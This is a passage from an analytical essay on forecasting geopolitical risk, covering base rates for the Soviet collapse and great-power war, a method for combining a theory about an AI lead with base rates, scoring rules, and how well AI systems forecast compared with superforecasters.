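The simplest base rate comes from the Soviet Union's own history, which by the end of 1985 included 63 years without a break-up. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened adds one imaginary break-up and one imaginary quiet year to that record. This gives a 1 in 65 chance of a break-up in the following year and an 8.6% chance over six years.

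A wider reference class is all independent states between 1945 and 1985, four of which clearly split. Senegal left the Mali Federation in 1960, Syria left its union with Egypt in 1961, Singapore separated from Malaysia in 1965, and Bangladesh won independence from Pakistan in a war in 1971. The three peaceful cases were all unions less than four years old. Independent states had about 4,500 years of existence in this period, so three peaceful cases imply a chance of about 0.4% that a given state would split peacefully within six years.

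A forecaster could also have looked only at great powers, none of which had broken up in peacetime since 1815.

The closest thing to a systematic count comes from the long-range forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored in 2022. They had chosen 40 places where a newspaper reader in 1997 could imagine a border moving or a region seceding, and nine had changed by 2022. A forecaster in 1985 could not have used these figures. Most of the nine changes also involved fighting, as between Ethiopia and Eritrea or Russia and Ukraine.

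| Reference class | Count | Implied chance over six years |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union, 1922–85 | No break-up in 63 years | 8.6% |
| Places where change was imaginable, 1997–2022 | 9 of 40 in 25 years | 5.9% |
| Great powers in peacetime, 1815–1985 | None in about 1,000 years of existence | 0.6% |
| Independent states, 1945–85 | 3 peaceful break-ups in about 4,500 years of existence | 0.4% |

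The two higher figures also cover violent break-ups. Halving them is a guess at how to correct for this, and the average of all four is then about 2%. A 2% forecast that the Soviet Union would dissolve would have received a Brier score of 0.96, and a forecast of zero would have received 1, the worst possible score.

The difference matters more to a government that has many unlikely events to worry about. If a foreign ministry tracks 50 unrelated upheavals and each has a 2% chance of happening within six years, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen. The ministry cannot say which, but it can keep money and staff free for a surprise. It would have no reason to do this if it had rounded each chance down to zero.

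### Adding up risk over the years

Some of these conversions rely on a formula that insurers use. If an event has a chance f of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. The chance that a year passes without the event is 1 − f, so the chance that all T years do is (1 − f)^T.

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, which comes to 63.4% over a century. People who add up the yearly figures get 100%, and people who average them get 1%.

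Their own forecasters made neither of these mistakes, but most raised their estimates too slowly for longer periods. If an event has a 20% chance of happening within five years and the risk stays constant, it has a 36% chance of happening within ten years and a 67% chance within 25. Most forecasts that started at 10% or more rose by less than a constant risk implies. The proliferation specialists, who were also the most accurate on that subject, came closest to the constant-risk estimates.

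The formula assumes that the yearly risk is constant, that one year does not affect the next, and that the forecaster knows what the risk is. If a forecaster thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the average is 1%. But the risk over a century is 43%, not the 63% that a known yearly risk of 1% would give, because there is a 50% chance that the yearly risk is zero. A forecaster who is unsure which theory is right should therefore calculate the long-term risk under each theory and average the results, rather than average the yearly rates first.

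### Which wars to count

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, produced the best-known base rate for war between the United States and China. In *Destined for War* (2017), he listed 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

Critics object to some of the cases. Japan's economy in 1941 was far smaller than America's and was not about to overtake it. The cases also overlap, since Germany appears in four of them, so they are not 16 independent tests. Some also cover very long periods, such as Allison's case of the Habsburgs and the Ottomans, which spans most of two centuries. Neighbouring empires rarely went that long without fighting.

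Allison's 75% has no time limit, so the chance of war in any ten years depends on how long a typical rivalry lasted. His figure implies a 29% chance if it lasted 40 years and 13% if it lasted 100.

Nuclear weapons raise a bigger problem, because 14 of the 16 cases began before anyone had them. The other two are the Cold War and Germany's rise relative to Britain and France since the 1990s. Neither led to war, though Germany, Britain and France were allies throughout.

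A forecaster can avoid Allison's choices by counting wars with a great power on each side. Between 1815 and 1945 there were seven: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870 over Italy and Germany, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. That averages one every 19 years, which implies a 43% chance that some pair of great powers will fight in a given decade.

There have been no great-power wars since 1945, or one if China counted as a great power when its troops fought the Americans in Korea. If the old rate had continued, the chance of no such war in 81 years would have been about 1%, and the chance of at most one would have been about 6%. So the rate has probably fallen. But at a rate of 1% a year, there would still be a 44% chance of 81 years without a great-power war.

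The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested the idea that war is in decline, and his results give a reason not to assume that the danger has gone. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he found that states did not become less likely to start conflicts in the two centuries before the Cold War ended, although the rate fell afterwards. He also found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow enormous. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could distinguish it from chance.

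| Reference class | Count | Implied chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All great powers, 1815–1945 | 7 wars in 130 years | 43% |
| Allison's rivalries, if each lasted 40 years | 12 wars in 16 cases | 29% |
| Allison's rivalries, if each lasted 100 years | 12 wars in 16 cases | 13% |
| All great powers since 1945, without Korea | No wars in 81 years | 11% |

The last figure uses Laplace's rule and covers every pair of great powers. The United States and China are only one pair, though probably one of the most dangerous. A forecaster who assigned them about 40% of the total risk would get roughly 0.5% a year, or 5% over a decade. The defensible range for a decade therefore runs from about 5% to about 40%, depending mainly on whether the forecaster counts the years before 1945.

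Expert surveys point to the lower end. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, or roughly 0.24% and 0.05% a year. These annual rates are below 0.5% partly because two great powers could fight without killing 10 million people with nuclear weapons. The experts knew the history of the nuclear age, so their answers are not independent of that history.

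### Adding a theory to the count

A theory can now adjust the starting figure. All the inputs in the following example are invented, and only the method matters.

The forecaster begins with a base rate of 0.5% a year, or a 4.9% chance of war between the United States and China over ten years. Under a theory of preventive war along the lines of Fearon's model, the risk is 2% a year if one side gains a decisive lead in AI, or 18.3% over ten years. Without such a lead, the risk stays at the base rate. The forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of a decisive lead and a 30% chance that the theory is right.

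If the theory is right, the risk is 0.2 × 18.3% + 0.8 × 4.9%, or 7.6%. If it is wrong, the risk is 4.9%. Weighting these by 30% and 70% gives a forecast of 5.7%.

If the lead then appears, the forecaster can drop the 20%, and the risk over the next ten years becomes 0.3 × 18.3% + 0.7 × 4.9%, or 8.9%.

| Confidence in the theory | Forecast now | Forecast if one side gains a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
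| 0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| 30% | 5.7% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 6.2% | 11.6% |
| 100% | 7.6% | 18.3% |

People who disagree completely about the theory differ by less than three percentage points in their estimates of the current risk, because a decisive lead is unlikely in this example. If the lead appeared, they would differ by more than 13 points. It is therefore more useful for them to argue about what to do if a lead appears than about the current risk.

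The choice of reference class affects today's forecast much more. If the theory still quadruples the base rate, a base rate of 0.1% a year gives a forecast of 1.2%, while a base rate of 1.2% a year, about the rate for all great powers since 1945, gives 13%. Scenario writers usually discuss their theory at length and say little about the base rate, although it can change the forecast about tenfold.

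For simplicity, the example assumes that a lead exists for the whole ten years. If the lead appeared halfway through, the theory would imply a risk of 11.8% instead of 18.3%.

The same method would have improved the 1985 forecast. If a forecaster had started from the 2% base rate, given Randall Collins's theory of imperial overstretch a 20% chance of being right, and taken it to imply a 20% chance of Soviet break-up within six years, the combined forecast would have been 5.6%. (The second figure is generous, since Collins expected the process to take decades.) Then Gorbachev announced his unilateral troop cuts. If the forecaster thought such a retreat six times as likely under Collins's theory as otherwise, confidence in the theory would have risen from 20% to 60%, and the forecast for the next six years to about 13%. Survival would still have been the most likely outcome, but a 13% chance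 of break-up is high enough to justify a contingency plan.

Williams and colleagues asked for forecasts in a similar form. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Together, these medians imply that about half the total risk comes from futures in which China invades. The median expert also thought the risk would stay the same if missile submarines became easier to detect. This fits poorly with the view that AI could undermine deterrence by exposing submarines, although the question was not about AI, and submarines might be only one of several forces at risk.

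Forecasters should publish their component probabilities as well as the overall forecast. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both gave North Korea an 18% chance of getting a nuclear weapon within ten years. The first thought the regime had only a 20% chance of surviving but would very probably build a bomb if it did. The second gave it a 90% chance of surviving but only a 20% chance of then building a bomb. The regime survived and tested a bomb in 2006. The two would get identical Brier scores, even though the first better understood the regime's nuclear plans and the second its hold on power.

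### Does AI have a reference class?

Many people would reject combining theory with base rates here because nothing like advanced AI has existed before. Katzenstein's distinction between calculable risk and uncertainty supports this view.

However, the Soviet collapse was also unprecedented, yet a forecaster could have roughly estimated its probability. New events usually have familiar parts. A war over AI, for example, would be a war between nuclear powers and would probably begin as a diplomatic crisis, and there are many past crises from which to calculate a base rate.

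The closest past cases to the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe are attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. American officials discussed attacking China's programme in the early 1960s, and President Kennedy took the idea seriously, but the United States did not attack. So governments sometimes attack a rival's dangerous technology, but none of these targets had nuclear weapons. No government has bombed a nuclear-armed state's weapons programme, so these cases include no precedent for China bombing American data centres.

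A stronger objection is that AI could change the frequencies themselves. If AI made a disarming first strike possible, the peace since 1945 would be a poor guide to the future. Base rates from the recent past have failed before, doing worse than chance in Tetlock's first study. But this is a reason to include the theory while keeping the base rate. Someone who thinks AI will probably undermine deterrence can give the theory a weight of 70% instead of 30%.

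Katzenstein could reply that the 70% is also made up. It is certainly a judgement, and the 8.9% is no more exact than "around one in ten". But writing the numbers down lets two people who disagree find out whether they disagree about the past, about AI or about how leaders behave. They can also change their numbers as events happen, provided they know which events to look for.

### Early-warning questions

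*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes a way to find those events by combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting, two methods whose supporters tend to distrust each other. Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, developed scenarios after the Second World War because there was no experience of nuclear war to learn from, and he thought imagined cases could provide an "ersatz experience". Forecasters object that a good story feels more probable than it is. People may even think a war with China that starts near Taiwan is more likely than a war with China from any cause.

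But good forecasters' accuracy fades over three to five years, and they can answer only narrow questions. A government wants to know how far China will threaten its interests over several decades, and nobody can score an answer to that.

Scoblic and Tetlock suggest writing a set of short-term questions for each scenario, whose answers would show which scenario is becoming more likely. Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" is too vague. The questions should also cover different subjects, so that one misleading sign isn't enough to make a scenario look more likely.

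Their example used four scenarios for China in 2050 from a RAND report, ranging from triumph to implosion. Two signs of triumph would have been Chinese control of Itu Aba, a Taiwanese-held island in the South China Sea, by the end of 2020 and economic growth above 10% in 2023. Neither happened, but few people had expected either, so this is only slight evidence against triumph.

They also asked when China's state television network would have more weekly viewers in Africa than the American broadcaster Voice of America. This turned out to be a poor indicator. The Trump administration put almost all of Voice of America's staff on leave in 2025, so China's network could now pull ahead because of a decision in Washington.

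The next table applies the method to the worked example's theory that a decisive lead in AI makes war much more likely. The rival view is that nuclear deterrence keeps the risk unchanged. The probabilities are again invented.

| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance if the theory is right | Chance if deterrence holds |
|---|---|---|
| Either government publicly blames the other for a cyberattack that shut a large AI data centre for at least a week | 15% | 3% |
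| Either government announces that it is leaving the AI incident-reporting channel | 40% | 20% |
| China puts its leading AI companies under one state-run programme | 35% | 15% |

If none of these happens, confidence in the theory should, by Bayes' theorem, fall from 30% to about 18%. If only the reporting channel closes, it should rise to about 37%. If all three happen, it should rise to about 91%, and the forecast probability of war in the decade after a decisive lead would rise from 8.9% to 17%.

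The 91% is too high because these events would tend to happen together. A single serious quarrel could cause all three, which would then count as little more than one piece of evidence. A good set of questions would include some whose answers don't depend on such a quarrel, such as how many months Chinese companies take to match a new American model.

Scoblic and Tetlock also point out that forecasts, unlike ordinary warning signs, let governments act before anything has happened. If good forecasters raise their estimate of the chance of a cyberattack on a data centre from 3% to 10%, officials can strengthen its defences straight away.

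### Bets between rival schools

People who believe a theory are likely to choose questions that suit it and make excuses if the answers go against them. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a remedy based on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's idea of adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together.

Their version has three rules. Each side must be able to state the other's argument to the other's satisfaction. Both must agree in advance to limit the excuses they will accept for an unwelcome result. And both must say how likely they think each result is and how much it would change their minds.

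They apply this to their own dispute with sceptics, who doubt that anyone can forecast politics far ahead. Suppose the sceptics give a 10% chance that a jointly designed study will find a sizeable advantage for experts on questions more than 25 years ahead, and Tetlock's side gives it 50%. If the study found the advantage, an observer who had trusted both sides equally should become 83% confident in Tetlock's side. If it did not, that confidence should fall to 36%. A positive result would move the observer further than a negative one because the sceptics had called it unlikely.

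The researchers suggest each side nominate some questions that are hard for the other, to stop either from choosing easy ones. Reviewers would then grade both sides on how readily they dismissed bad news and whether they came up with new ideas to test. Anyone who backed out of a bet without a testable reason would get a failing grade.

IR theorists could have made such bets before 1989. Waltz expected the Cold War to last as long as there were two superpowers, and Mueller thought it might end if the Soviet Union gave up its ideological mission. In 1988 they could have agreed on what would count as the end of the Cold War, and each stated the chance that it would end by 1995 with both superpowers still in place. Scholars would then have learned more from 1989 than that everyone was surprised.

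In the AI dispute, Jeffrey Ding and Leopold Aschenbrenner could also each state the chance that a country with a one-year lead in the best models will, three years later, have an economy growing at least two percentage points faster than its nearest rival's. A bet about war would be much less useful, because most theories imply that war probably won't occur within ten years.

The proposal's main weakness is that nobody has to take part. A well-known author gains little by risking their reputation on a question that an opponent helped to write. Journals and funders could change this by requiring such bets, but few do.

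### Scoring rare disasters

The Brier score gives forecasters little incentive to take unlikely disasters seriously. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980, and one who gave it a 0.1% chance scores 0.998, which is only slightly worse even though the forecast was ten times lower.

The logarithmic score treats them very differently. It is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not, where f is the stated probability and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower is better for both scores.

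| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite | 0 |

Under the log score, each tenfold cut in the stated probability adds 2.3 to the penalty if the event happens. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. Like the Brier score, the log score still rewards forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe.

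In the 1985 exercise, forecasts of 2% and zero received Brier scores of 0.96 and 1. Their log scores would be 3.9 and infinity, so log scoring better reflects the difference between thinking the Soviet collapse unlikely and thinking it impossible.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend the log score for catastrophes because it heavily penalizes giving a low probability to something that then happens, and society also has much more to lose from ignoring a disaster than from overestimating a small risk. They calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the proliferation specialists would have scored worse than the generalists (3.21 against 2.63), because the specialists had thought war less likely.

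Their own data show one practical difficulty. Forecasters were told to round very small chances down, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers had to change each zero to 1% before they could calculate log scores.

Forecasters who fear an infinite penalty may also overcorrect by giving every event at least a 1% chance. That is harmless for a single question, but repeating it every year seriously exaggerates the long-run probability, since 1% a year compounds to 63% over a century.

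No scoring rule can make up for a lack of events. A forecaster who puts the yearly risk of great-power war at 0.5% and another who puts it at 0.05% will get almost the same score every year until a war starts. It would take about 660 years of peace for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. In the meantime, the best available way to check such forecasters is to score them on more frequent events that can lead to war, such as crises and military clashes.

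### AI systems as forecasters

Answering large sets of such questions by hand is slow and expensive. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026), hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while AI systems can now do similar work almost at once.

The best AI systems forecast ordinary short-term questions about as well as the best people. ForecastBench continually compares AI systems with superforecasters. When Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger updated it in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need another 10 to 15 years to match the top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen, who proved closer, expected one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems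 were statistically level with superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. In the near-tie Wilson reported between professionals and AI systems, however, four of the ten professionals beat every AI system. A team of all 274 systems scored far worse against the professionals than a team of the ten best systems.

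Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity between AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its criticisms are specific. The test compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although the Good Judgment Project had found that teams do better. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

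Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Some of those taken from markets are about topics such as football goals or whether a month will be the warmest on record, and few resemble the new and poorly documented situations that governments ask about. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. A system that copies market prices will look skilful wherever a good market exists, but most questions about Chinese decisions on AI have no such market.

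The tests mix politics with economics, sport and other subjects, so none of these results measures geopolitical skill alone. AI systems are probably close to the best human forecasters on short-term geopolitical questions with plenty of recent news, such as whether a ceasefire will last until March. The results are much weaker evidence of how well AI systems would forecast something like whether China will attack a data centre within ten years.

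AI systems have one clear advantage in combining theories with base rates, because they can answer far more questions than people can. A forecaster who wants to allow for ten yes-or-no conditions has to consider 1,024 combinations. No human team would do that, but an AI system could do it at a somewhat higher cost.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that the systems had improved but were still behind superforecasters. The institute is preparing a test that should measure the gap better. Even a good conditional forecast may not show cause and effect, because whatever gives one side a decisive lead might also make war more likely by itself. To see how well AI systems handle causal questions, the institute is using Freeciv,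 a civilisation-building strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see how much that change affects the outcome, which is impossible with the Cold War.

AI systems and superforecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, before the end of the year. AI solved one within a few months.

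An AI system could therefore estimate well how often crises lead to war. It would be least reliable on the two figures in the worked example that came from thinking about AI: the 20% chance that one side gains a decisive lead and the 2% yearly risk of war if it does.
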